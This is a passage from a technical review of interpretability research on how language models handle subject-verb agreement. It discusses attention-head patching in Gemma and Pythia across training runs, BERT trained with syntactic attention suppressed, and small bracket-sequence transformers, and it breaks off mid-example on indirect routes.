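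The task is also unusual, because asking for a conjugation may draw on what a model has learned from grammar tables, and Spanish speakers normally leave out *yo*. Removing the items that a model got wrong makes the maps easier to interpret, but the maps then describe only successful cases and cannot show which heads cause errors.

MultiBLiMP (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar test possible on ordinary sentences, with more than 128,000 minimal pairs for subject-verb agreement in 101 languages. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses these pairs to find the units in a Gemma model that respond most differently to correct and incorrect verbs. Across 57 languages, the overlap between these units increased with the languages' syntactic similarity (rank correlation 0.46). Among all the languages tested, the overlap ranged from 72% for Czech and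 Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Sharing between languages therefore extends beyond conjugation prompts, although this comparison measures which units respond and doesn't test whether they cause the model's choice of verb.

### The same heads and the same computation

Two languages with matching maps could still use the same head in different ways. Ferrando and Costa-jussà addressed this for English and Spanish by using a direction they had found in English to change Spanish verbs.

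Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, applied the same idea more widely, covering 15 languages and four models across three constructions. For number, they used sentences such as *The man near the cabinet is* and *The men near the cabinet are*. They trained a direction $a$ of length one so that changing the residual stream along it would switch the verb. If $h$ is the vector in one sentence and $h'$ the vector at the same place in the other, the altered vector is

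$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \big((h' - h) \cdot a\big)\,a$$

This replaces the part of $h$ along $a$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Boguraev and colleagues then used the direction learned in one language to patch between sentences in another, for example Italian sentences with *è* ("is") and *sono* ("are").

Directions learned in one language worked in other languages significantly better than the controls did. One control paired the same sentence beginnings with unrelated words such as *dog* and *run*, and another applied directions learned for a different construction. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Transfer is better evidence of a shared computation than a correlation between maps, because it shows that the model's later layers respond to the same change in both languages.

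Mueller and colleagues had found less sharing at the level of neurons. In XGLM, a multilingual model that reads from left to right, the most important neurons overlapped between languages more than chance would predict, but most were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, languages rarely shared any of these neurons. This finding and the finding of more sharing can both be correct. The models differ, and two languages can also share a direction without having the same top 30 neurons, because a direction can combine small contributions from many neurons.

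The sentences with *near the cabinet* also test grammar better than the conjugation prompts do. As in the Gemma experiment, these sentences rule out agreement with the nearest noun but not with the first noun, so the shared direction could encode the number of the first noun rather than the number of the subject.

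## Following agreement heads through the training of Pythia

Almost all the experiments so far examined a model only after training, and most examined a model from only one training run. Such an experiment can find a head that carries grammatical number, but it can't show whether other heads did so earlier in training or whether a second run would have produced a similar head. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues investigated both questions in Pythia, a family of openly available models.

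### The models and the sentences

Pythia's developers saved 154 copies of each model's weights, called checkpoints, during training, the last at step 143,000. Yao and colleagues followed Pythia-1b, which has about a billion parameters and 16 layers of 8 heads each, and ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. Nine of those runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). They use the same training text and settings as the original run but different random seeds, which change the initial weights and how documents are grouped into batches, so differences between the runs are due to chance.

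The sentences follow the pattern of *The key to the cabinet is*, but with people, as in *The guard near the doctors*. The second noun is singular as often as plural, so it is an attractor in half of the sentences. The model chooses between singular verbs (*is*, *was*, *has*) and plural ones (*are*, *were*, *have*). The two sentences in a pair differ only in the subject. Yao and colleagues used 400 pairs to search for important components and a separate 192 to measure their effects.

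### Necessity and sufficiency

Their main measure is the agreement gap. Take a sentence $b$, such as *The guard near the doctors*, and its partner $s$, *The guards near the doctors*. If $\ell_b$ is the verb form that is correct for $b$, and $\ell_s$ the form that is correct for $s$, the gap is the average over all pairs of

$$\log \frac{P(\ell_b)}{P(\ell_s)}$$

The gap is the logit difference between the two forms, averaged over sentences. $G^b$ is the gap when the model reads $b$, and $G^s$ is the gap when it reads $s$. A model that handles agreement correctly has a positive $G^b$ and a negative $G^s$. In the fully trained Pythia-1b, they are 3.48 and −3.48. With natural logarithms, this means the correct form is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one.

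The necessity of a component $C$ is the share of the gap that disappears when its average output replaces its actual output. Its sufficiency is the effect of patching in its output from $s$, as a share of the whole difference between the two sentences:

$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^b}, \qquad \mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

The most important head in the finished Pythia-1b is 13-7. (It has the same label as the main head in Gemma, but only by coincidence, since the two are different heads in different models.) Averaging its output lowers the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, and patching moves it to −1.25:

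$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{3.48 - 1.15}{3.48} = 67\%, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{3.48 + 1.25}{3.48 + 3.48} = 68\%$$

A necessity of 100% would mean that the model had no preference left. On the sufficiency scale, 50% means the same, and anything higher reverses the average preference. Patching head 13-7 makes the verb form that fits the other sentence about 3.5 times as probable as the correct one.

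"Sufficient" is weaker here than in everyday use. The rest of the model still processes $b$ as usual, so a score of 68% does not mean that the head could produce agreement without the other heads. Africa tested the circuit in GPT-2 for that stronger kind of sufficiency.

The two scores are also not independent evidence of the head's importance. Singular and plural subjects are equally common in the search pairs, so the head's average output should lie about halfway between its singular and plural outputs. Averaging should then move the gap about half as far as patching does, and because its denominator is also half as large, the two percentages come out alike. The actual shifts are 2.33 for averaging and 4.73 for patching, which suggests that the verb responds almost linearly to this head.

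### Agreement by step 2,000

Yao and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model prefers the right verb in both sentences. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always preferred the singular verb would score 0%. Up to step 512, every model scored below 2%, because they preferred the singular verb whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, Pythia-1b was correct on 99.0% of pairs, and the ten runs of Pythia-410m had a median of 96.9%.

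In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett offer an explanation for the early preference. They tracked Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters on similar sentences and split the results by whether each noun was singular or plural. At first, the models preferred whichever verb form was more common in the training text. This was *is* for *be* and the plural for other verbs, because a form like *admire* is also the infinitive. The models then started to match the verb to the noun directly before it, which made them worse on some sentences with attractors. They improved on every type of sentence only after that.

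Pythia-1b still makes some attraction errors at the end of training. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end, or from 2 wrong pairs to 10, and the final errors occur when the second noun differs in number from the subject. Yao and colleagues find the decline "somewhat mysterious". The average agreement gap still grew over the same period, from 3.21 to 3.48, because stronger preferences in most sentences outweighed a few reversals. Patching cannot explain the errors because both sentences of a pair contain the same second noun, so the experiment traces how the subject's number reaches the verb, not how the attractor's number interferes.

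### The heads change

While agreement in Pythia-1b stayed accurate, the heads that carry it changed. The table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Head 15-7 | Head 15-2 | Head 13-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | under 2% |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
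| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Ablating head 15-7 in the finished model would show that it hardly matters for agreement, but the same ablation at step 5,000 would have shown it to be the most important head.

The new head also reads the subject's number from more positions. Yao and colleagues tested this by patching only what a head receives from one position at a time. At step 2,000, nearly all of the effect of head 15-7 came from the subject. In the finished model, head 13-7 also reads the number from the preposition, and this connection has about half the effect of the one to the subject (0.18 against 0.38), up from about an eighth at step 18,000. An earlier head must have copied the subject's number to the preposition, as happens at *that* in Gemma. This indirect route strengthened long after accuracy had levelled off. A mask that hid the subject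 from the last position, as in the French experiments, would have removed almost the only source of number for these heads at step 2,000, but in the finished model they could still get it from the preposition.

The ten runs of Pythia-410m change by different amounts. In the table below, the percentage after each head is again the lower of its two scores. The last two columns give the approximate number of neurons at the subject that have at least 50% necessity and sufficiency together.

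| Run | Main head, step 2,000 | Main head, end | Neurons, step 2,000 | Neurons, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22-11 (70%) | 22-11 (65%) | 766 | 12 |
| 1 | 19-15 (90%) | 19-15 (81%) | 462 | 6 |
| 2 | 23-10 (49%) | 21-9 (34%) | 345 | 48 |
| 3 | 23-11 (56%) | 23-0 (53%) | 491 | 30 |
| 4 | 17-8 (94%) | 22-6 (71%) | 446 | 255 |
| 5 | 20-15 (80%) | 20-15 (88%) | 477 | 29 |
| 6 | 21-6 (42%) | 22-4 (56%) | 569 | 8 |
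| 7 | 17-3 (69%) | 17-3 (51%) | 473 | 14 |
| 8 | 22-7 (85%) | 16-13 (49%) | 467 | 14 |
| 9 | 23-1 (59%) | 16-14 (32%) | 472 | 58 |

No run has the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. This exaggerates the change, because the third head may contribute so little that a small fluctuation alters the list. In Pythia-1b, the third head scores only about 6% to 7% at these two checkpoints. The main head is a better guide, and it changes in six of the ten runs. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified runs 3 and 4 as outliers, with sudden jumps in prediction error during training. The main head changes in half of the other runs.

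### Fewer neurons

Yao and colleagues multiplied each feed-forward neuron's activation at the subject by the gradient of the agreement gap to estimate how strongly the neuron supports the correct verb. They then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked neurons whose necessity and sufficiency both reached 50%. They tested group sizes in powers of two and interpolated between them, so the neuron counts are estimates.

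In Pythia-1b the group shrank from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000, then grew to 41 and ended at 31. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 were already in the group at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in it at the end of training. But the head that passes on their effect changed. When Yao and colleagues patched single neurons while blocking one head or the other, most of the effect passed through head 15-7 early in training and through head 13-7 later.

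In run 3 of Pythia-410m, prediction error jumped around step 83,000, and the group of neurons changed completely. None of the 12 neurons from step 50,000 are in the final group of 30. The jump did not damage the model's agreement, but a similar jump in run 4, around step 123,000, did. That model relearned agreement before training ended, using 255 neurons, only one of which was among the earlier 35.

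Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also found continuing change in Pythia-1b. They trained a crosscoder, a network that describes the vectors of several checkpoints with one shared set of features. Accuracy on English agreement had levelled off by 4 billion training tokens (about step 2,000), but the features that mattered for agreement kept changing until 286 billion. Early features responded to specific strings or words, such as the ending *-ans* or the noun *woman*, while later ones responded to broader classes, such as plural nouns for people. One feature that mattered almost exclusively at the last checkpoint detects prepositions. This fits the late growth of the route through the preposition, although Bayazit and colleagues did not test that connection. They labelled the features by hand and estimated their effects from gradients, so this is weaker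 causal evidence than patching.

### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit for the fully trained Pythia-1b. It consists of head 13-7, ten neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12, and eight neurons at the last position in layers 14 and 15. For comparison, the table includes the same head with all the neurons at those positions and layers, about 6,000 times as many.

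| Component | Gap after averaging | Necessity | Gap after patching | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 13-7 | +1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| One dimension of the head | +1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
| Its other 255 dimensions | +3.64 | −4.5% | +3.71 | −3.3% |
| Head and 18 neurons | +0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| Head and all neurons in these layers | +0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |

Changing the single dimension has slightly more effect than changing the whole head, because the other 255 dimensions weakly counteract it. Yao and colleagues trained this direction to switch the verb, so its success is partly a result of that training. Their finding that changing the rest of the head's output has almost no effect is more informative.

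Yao and colleagues chose the neurons partly by hand. They took the top-ranked neurons, added a few suggested by another method, and then dropped the three whose removal had the least effect. They acknowledge that this involved several judgment calls and that a smaller or better circuit may exist. But the choice is not arbitrary, since all 18 neurons are among the top 35 under two different rankings. The unselected neurons in the same layers matter little. When Yao and colleagues gave all of them the values from sentences with the opposite subject number, the gap stayed at 3.54.

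The ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns. One in layer 5 has an average activation of 3.3 on plural nouns, but about −0.1 on both singular nouns and non-nouns. The singular therefore seems to be the default in this circuit, as Solinsky and Pakhomov had argued for Pythia-70m. Of the eight neurons at the last position, three favour the correct verb and five oppose it. Averaging the outputs of those five increases the gap by about 25%.

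Yao and colleagues tested the plural-noun neurons on nouns directly after *The*. A neuron can detect plural nouns without distinguishing subjects from other nouns, so these neurons may well respond in the same way to an attractor such as *doctors*. If so, something else has to select *guard*, presumably the attention of head 13-7, which reads from the subject and the preposition. The circuit explains how number information moves once the head attends to the right positions, but not how the head finds those positions, which is the part of agreement that requires grammar.

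Some of the number information also travels outside the circuit, because the correct verb is still about twice as probable as the wrong one when the whole circuit is averaged. Head 15-2 and neurons at the preposition account for some of this remaining preference. Yao and colleagues also left the feed-forward network of layer 0 out of the circuit, because averaging it at the subject makes the model's predictions much worse in general. They suspect that this layer builds the number information that the circuit carries.

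### New sentences

Yao and colleagues found the circuit with prepositional phrases and then tested it on other sentences without changing its components.

| Sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | *The guard near the doctors* | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | *The guard that liked the doctor* | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | *The guard that the doctor liked* | 76% | 80% |
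| No second noun | *The guard* | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText (from Wikipedia) | *The origins of Imagism* | 73% | 82% |
| Opening phrase | *At the office, the guard near the doctors* | not reported | 85% |
| Final adverb | *The guard near the doctors often* | not reported | 42% |

The circuit also works with 13 new subject nouns (82% sufficiency) and 36 new verbs (85%), so it does not depend on the original vocabulary. The WikiText set contains only 80 sentences, for which Yao and colleagues wrote the partners by hand.

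The opening phrase rules out the heuristic of agreeing the verb with the first noun, which the GPT-2 and Gemma experiments could not rule out. *Office* is the first noun in both sentences of a pair, so a model using this heuristic would have equal values of $G^b$ and $G^s$, but the values are +4.33 and −4.31. A model that agreed the verb with the noun before the preposition or *that* would still succeed on all template sentences that contain a second noun, and the growing route through the preposition would be consistent with such a rule.

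The circuit largely fails when an adverb follows the second noun. Patching lowers the gap from 3.70 to 0.56 but doesn't reverse it, although the unaltered model handles these sentences well. Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the last position work only directly after a noun phrase. If so, head 13-7 may still deliver the grammatical number after an adverb such as *often*, and other neurons may use it to choose the verb. Patching the head alone in these sentences could test this. So far, the circuit accounts for several common sentence patterns but not agreement in general.

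A second weakness is that patched values do not always transfer well between types of sentence. Values from relative clauses have a sufficiency of 95% to 97% in sentences with a prepositional phrase. Values from sentences like *The guard* reach only 59%, probably because the subject is already the last word in those sentences. Transfer in the opposite direction, into *The guard*, works well (85% to 93%).

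### Other runs and earlier work

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had already followed Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. They also found that heads exchange roles while performance stays the same. In Pythia-160m, for instance, a head that copied names stopped doing so after about 30 billion tokens. But their main conclusion was that the overall algorithm remains the same even when different heads carry it out.

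Tigges and colleagues tested this conclusion on only one task, choosing *Mary* after *When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to*. They also searched for agreement circuits, using 200 sentences such as *The keys on the cabinet*, but did not examine whether the algorithm for agreement was stable. The results from Pythia-1b suggest that it is mostly stable. At every stage after agreement appears, neurons at the subject register the plural and a late head moves it to the last position. However, the growing use of the preposition is a change in the algorithm, not just in the heads that perform it.

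The two studies seem to disagree on circuit size. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits are larger in larger models and that their size fluctuates during training without a clear pattern, whereas Yao and colleagues found that circuits usually shrink during training. But Tigges and colleagues counted whole attention heads and feed-forward networks. They counted a network once whether five or five hundred of its neurons mattered, so their method would miss most of the shrinkage.

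Training runs also differ in how many heads agreement depends on. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, patched heads at the last word in ten runs of Pythia-160m, whose accuracy on agreement ranged from 94.5% to 99.2%. Patching the single most effective head switched the verb in 84% of sentence pairs in one run but only 15% in another. Switching the verb in more than 90% of pairs took two to four heads. They also compared successive checkpoints of nearly equal accuracy across four tasks, including agreement. The smallest set of heads that passed the 90% threshold changed in 83 of 161 comparisons, but the head with the largest average effect changed in only 21. A slight shift can move a set across the threshold, so these sets are less stable than the main head.

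Chance may affect where a mechanism forms more than when it forms. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined heads that attend to the preceding word, which could copy a subject's number to the preposition after it. In separate training runs of the tiny Pythia-14M, these heads appeared at similar times, between about steps 500 and 2,000, but in different places. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small models in the style of GPT-2 up to 50 times each and matched heads by their attention patterns. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity between runs was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream was more stable than the heads. This is a reason to expect number directions in the residual stream to recur more reliably than particular heads, although heads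 with similar attention patterns may carry different information.

A causal test that identifies a particular head therefore describes only one checkpoint of one training run, even when the model's accuracy hardly changes before or after. The same limit applies to head 0-10 in GPT-2 and head 13-7 in Gemma. Broader descriptions generalize better. In all ten runs of Pythia-410m, a few heads carry the subject's number to the last position, and the main one is in the last third of the network. The French masking results depend less on any single run, because Li and colleagues averaged over five separately trained transformers and did not attribute agreement to particular heads.

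## Altering attention in models trained for the purpose

Nobody knows the true mechanism of agreement in a model such as Pythia or Gemma, so researchers cannot check whether an experiment has identified the right heads. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), no established method yields a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

A finished model can also make up for what an experimenter removes. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might itself lead to such compensation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes the same effect for single heads, though the compensation is incomplete. A head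 may therefore matter in normal use even if ablating it changes little.

Researchers who train their own models can avoid some of these problems. They can stop a pattern of attention from forming, or choose a task so simple that they know what information the model needs.

### Attention that follows grammar

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, took the first approach with BERT. They started from dependency grammar, in which every word except the main one depends on another word, its parent. In *birds build large nests*, *birds* and *nests* depend on *build*, and *large* depends on *nests*. Some of BERT's heads specialise in one such relation, such as the one between verbs and their objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

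The scoring method treats each attention head as a crude parser. A head's predicted parent for a word is the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. For each grammatical relation, such as subject or object, the method keeps the most accurate head. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words whose parent these heads identify correctly. Many related words are neighbours, so a head that always attends to the next word will also identify some parents correctly.

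In normal training, the score jumps within a brief window while BERT's loss (its error in predicting hidden words) falls steeply. Accuracy on BLiMP, the collection of grammatical minimal pairs, starts to rise sharply only after the score levels off. The order was the same in all three training runs.

This order suggests that the attention structure helps BERT learn grammar, but does not prove it. Chen and colleagues also compared 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Those with higher attachment scores did no better on BLiMP.

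### Suppressing the structure during training

To test for a causal link, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss. An automatic parser marked the related words in the Wikipedia part of the training text. If $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from word $i$ to word $j$ in head $h$, the new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{related}} \Big( \max_h a^{(h)}_{ij} + \max_h a^{(h)}_{ji} \Big)$$

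where each maximum is over all heads in all layers. With a positive $\lambda$ (they used 0.001), training pushes BERT to avoid attention between related words. A negative $\lambda$ rewards such attention. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
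| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

The suppressed models are worse at grammar and at predicting words in general, but their general weakness does not explain the grammar result. After 300,000 steps, they had almost the same loss as the normal models after 100,000 steps (1.76 and 1.77), yet they scored 62% on BLiMP, compared with 74% for the normal models. The standard errors are up to 5 percentage points, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

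Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar is a little too strong, since the suppressed models still score above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers themselves say that the models eventually find other ways to represent some grammatical abilities. The penalty acts on the strongest head for each pair of words, so information could still pass in small amounts through many heads, or indirectly through a third word.

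Promoting the structure did not clearly improve grammar, and it made the loss much worse. In these models, BLiMP accuracy began to rise before the attachment score had levelled off, so Chen and colleagues infer that the structure may only need to reach a certain threshold. If all 25 finished models were above that threshold, this could also explain why they showed no correlation.

Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss at step 100,000, but the advantage had disappeared by step 300,000. After the penalty ended, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than in normal training. At about step 6,000, the suppressed models began to improve by another strategy, which seems to use more distant context. When Chen and colleagues kept the penalty on well past this point, the usual jump in the attachment score never occurred. Lifting the penalty while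 the models were changing strategy produced the worst models.

### Learning without a connection and working without it

Masking attention in a trained model tests whether the model can work without a connection it has always had. Chen and colleagues argue that poor performance under the mask can be misleading. The connection may be left over from an earlier stage of training but so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. Or the model may perform badly in any internal state unlike those that arose in training, as the French transformers may have done when masked.

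A model trained under the penalty has hundreds of thousands of steps to find a substitute for the missing structure. If its grammar is still worse at the end, the structure probably helps models learn grammar. Masking a finished model can't show this. But the experiment doesn't show that a normally trained BERT still uses the structure when it chooses a verb. A model could need certain heads to learn agreement and later rely on others, as Pythia-1b did during ordinary training.

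The penalty probably also reduces attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically related words are often close together. Chen and colleagues found that the nearest words no longer received most of the attention in suppressed models. Part of the drop on BLiMP could come from this change alone. Penalizing attention between equally close but unrelated words would be a useful control.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect some closely related property instead of the structure. They reply that the penalty targets syntax specifically, and that the rise on BLiMP followed the rise in the attachment score even when they shifted the timing of the latter. BLiMP covers much more than agreement, so its average does not show how much accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell.

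### Other models and smaller datasets

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, repeated parts of the experiment on models that, unlike BERT, read from left to right. In Pythia, the attachment score jumped after about 512 million tokens of training, and BLiMP accuracy rose sharply right after. They also trained small two-layer GPT-2 models with a similar penalty at two strengths. From the point in training where the structure normally forms, the unpenalised model did best on BLiMP and the most heavily penalised one did worst.

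Aoyama and Wilcox also compared suppressing attention during training with ablating heads afterwards. They measured how well a model's surprisal predicts human reading times, a fit that gets worse after the specialised heads form. Zeroing heads one at a time gave no clear evidence that these heads caused the decline, but suppressing syntactic attention during training tended to improve the fit. The two methods can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same kind of attention, although reading times are not a test of grammar.

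The structure also needs enough data. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, trained a small BERT on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 text sequences, repeating each set many times. On the smaller sets, the models soon memorised the text and the structure hardly developed. The structure appeared abruptly above a certain set size, which was about the same for the four most common relations, including the one linking subjects to their verbs.

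Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simplified attention model mathematically. In that model, two heads can diverge just by fitting chance variation in the data, before they respond to different real features. Distinct attention patterns are therefore not enough to show that heads have specialised in something useful.

### Bracket sequences

Even with altered training, the mechanism inside BERT remains unknown. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, chose a task where they could at least calculate the relevant information exactly. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on nested brackets such as `([{}])`. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find that earlier position and ignore any completed pairs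 in between, much as a verb must agree with its subject and not with the nouns between them.

At a closing bracket, the second layer usually gives about 98% or more of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Sharma and colleagues masked only this link and measured accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart, in four versions of the task. The accuracies with masking given here are calculated from the drops they report.

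| Types of bracket | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Accuracy with the link masked | Guessing the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5% |
| 30 | 14 | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 18 | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

With the link masked, the models do about as well as guessing the type of bracket would, so they seem to have no other way to get that information. Masking a random link instead lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on average. The French experiments had no such control.

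Sharma and colleagues also used activation patching. They changed the type of an opening bracket, then restored the original vector at the position where the model predicts the closing one. Restoring it just before the second layer's attention had no effect, which means that information about the bracket's type had not yet reached that position. Restoring it just after this attention step always recovered the right answer, but this was inevitable, as they point out, because no attention follows and so nothing from other positions can affect the prediction.

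### Depth and distance

The models' vectors also contain other information about structure. Sharma and colleagues trained probes to predict depth, the number of brackets still open, and the distance between two brackets in the nested structure. In the main model, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with true depth and 0.35 with true distance. To test whether the model needs this information, they removed the probe's directions from the residual stream:

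$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Here $h$ is the original vector, and the columns of $U$ are the directions to remove, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing eight distance directions lowered the main model's accuracy by 1.5 points, whereas removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a model can contain decodable information about structure that it does not need for its predictions. Results from the French probes had already suggested this.

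The evidence is weaker for distance than for depth because the distance probe was poor. On ordinary test sequences, its squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average distance.

When Sharma and colleagues also removed directions derived from the probes from the second layer's queries and keys, the attention weight on the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The model may therefore use some of the information about both properties to decide where to attend, even though it can do without it in the residual stream. They do not report the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys, so some of the fall may come from general damage to the model.

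The removal method can also miss information that the model certainly uses. A probe identified the type of the last open bracket perfectly from the residual stream, but removing the direction the probe used had much less effect than masking the attention link. The model computes its answer from the final residual stream, so the bracket type must be present there. The removal must therefore have come too early or been incomplete, and the same could be true of the removal of depth.

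### Subject-verb agreement in four training runs

Sharma and colleagues then trained the same small architecture on simple English sentences. Each sentence has one subject and up to three prepositional phrases, and ends with a marker where the model must supply a singular or plural verb. The nouns in the prepositional phrases are each singular or plural at random, independently of the subject, so making the verb agree with the nearest noun would often be wrong. Across four runs with different random seeds, accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.4%, however many extra nouns a sentence contained.

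In three runs, masking the single link from the verb position to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. The result is much clearer than those of the French experiments. The model has only one head per layer, and the templates contain no other word that reveals the subject's number.

In the fourth run, accuracy collapsed only when Sharma and colleagues masked both layers, rather than the second alone, because some information about the subject already passed through the first layer's attention. Someone who had trained only this model and masked only its second layer might have concluded that the link to the subject was unimportant. One of the extra bracket runs also used the first layer where the others used the second. Four runs are too few to estimate how common such alternatives are.

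The pilot shows that the models use the subject, but not that they identify it by its grammatical role. Sharma and colleagues argue that equal accuracy for any number of extra nouns rules out a positional shortcut. It rules out counting back a fixed number of words from the verb, but if the subject is always the first noun, as in *the key to the cabinets*, a model that attended to the first noun would give the same results with and without the mask.

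### Known tasks and known mechanisms

Knowing the task a model was trained on is not enough to tell which mechanism it has learned. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) also trained two-layer transformers on brackets. Many of their models were at least 97% accurate without concentrating their attention on the last open bracket.

Wen and colleagues proved why this is possible. A completed pair of brackets should not affect later predictions, so the contributions of the two brackets can cancel. If each opening bracket adds a vector to a sum and its closing bracket subtracts the same vector, only unmatched brackets still contribute. This can work even when attention is spread evenly over all positions, provided the rest of the network can recover the answer from the sum. Masking the link to one bracket might then do much less harm than in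 the models Sharma and colleagues trained.

To test the interventions themselves, researchers need models whose mechanism they fixed in advance. The program Tracr turns a written algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer. However, most of these weights are zero, so a method that works on such a model may fail on one with ordinary weights. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore used the algorithms to train new transformers. They assigned each step of an algorithm to particular heads or feed-forward networks, patched the algorithm and the transformer in the same way, and trained the transformer to match the algorithm's output.

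An earlier version of this training patched only the assigned components, so other heads could perform part of the computation while the assigned ones still passed every test. Gupta and colleagues also patched the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. In real models too, a head can respond to patching exactly as a hypothesis predicts while other heads perform part of the same computation.

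The collection contains 86 models with known circuits. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. A method that tests connections one at a time by patching did clearly better than one that learns which components to keep. A faster method that estimates the effects of patching from gradients did poorly, but a refined version did almost as well as the best method. Gradient-based rankings, like those of the neurons in Pythia, therefore need checking by direct intervention.

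These models allow a fair test of the methods, but they are small and each performs one narrow task. A method that works on them may therefore still fail on Pythia, though failure on them is a good reason to distrust it there. A more relevant test for subject-verb agreement would train one model to follow the grammatical subject and another to follow the first noun, then check which interventions can distinguish them.

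### How far the results carry over

The agreement pilot probably overstates how much an ordinary model depends on a single link. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks require retrieving only one earlier word, which may favour concentrated attention. The main bracket model has about 135,000 parameters, compared with about a billion in Pythia-1b, and its single head per layer leaves few other routes for the same information. In ordinary text, other words, such as an earlier verb, often show the subject's number too.

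Larger models, such as the fully trained Pythia-1b, resemble the fourth run more than the other three because information about the subject's number can reach the verb by more than one route. The small models are therefore more useful for showing what a mask can miss than for predicting how much accuracy a large model will lose.

The results from altered training are more likely to generalize, since Chen and colleagues used a full-sized BERT and ordinary text, and a similar penalty also harmed grammar in a left-to-right model. But that model had only two layers, and nobody has reported the same experiment on a large current model, which might have more ways around the penalty. Applying the penalty only to subjects and their verbs, and then testing agreement across attractors, would show how much of the effect concerns this relation.

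## Errors that attention interventions can produce

An intervention on attention can make a word or a head look unimportant although the model relies on it, or make it look important because the intervention damaged something else. Most of these errors can be partly corrected, but doing so usually requires more runs or more carefully built sentences.

### Indirect routes

Masking the attention link from the verb's position to the subject removes the subject's grammatical number only if no other word has a copy of it. In Gemma, the words between the subject and verb had copies. In one of the four small agreement models of Sharma and colleagues, some information about number had already passed through the first layer before the mask was applied in the second.

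An invented example shows how much the result depends on which positions the mask covers. In *the keys to the cabinet*, suppose that the last position receives +1.0 in favour of *are* directly from *keys* and +0.8 from a copy of the same information at *to*, that the rest of the model contributes −0.3, and, for simplicity, that these contributions add up.

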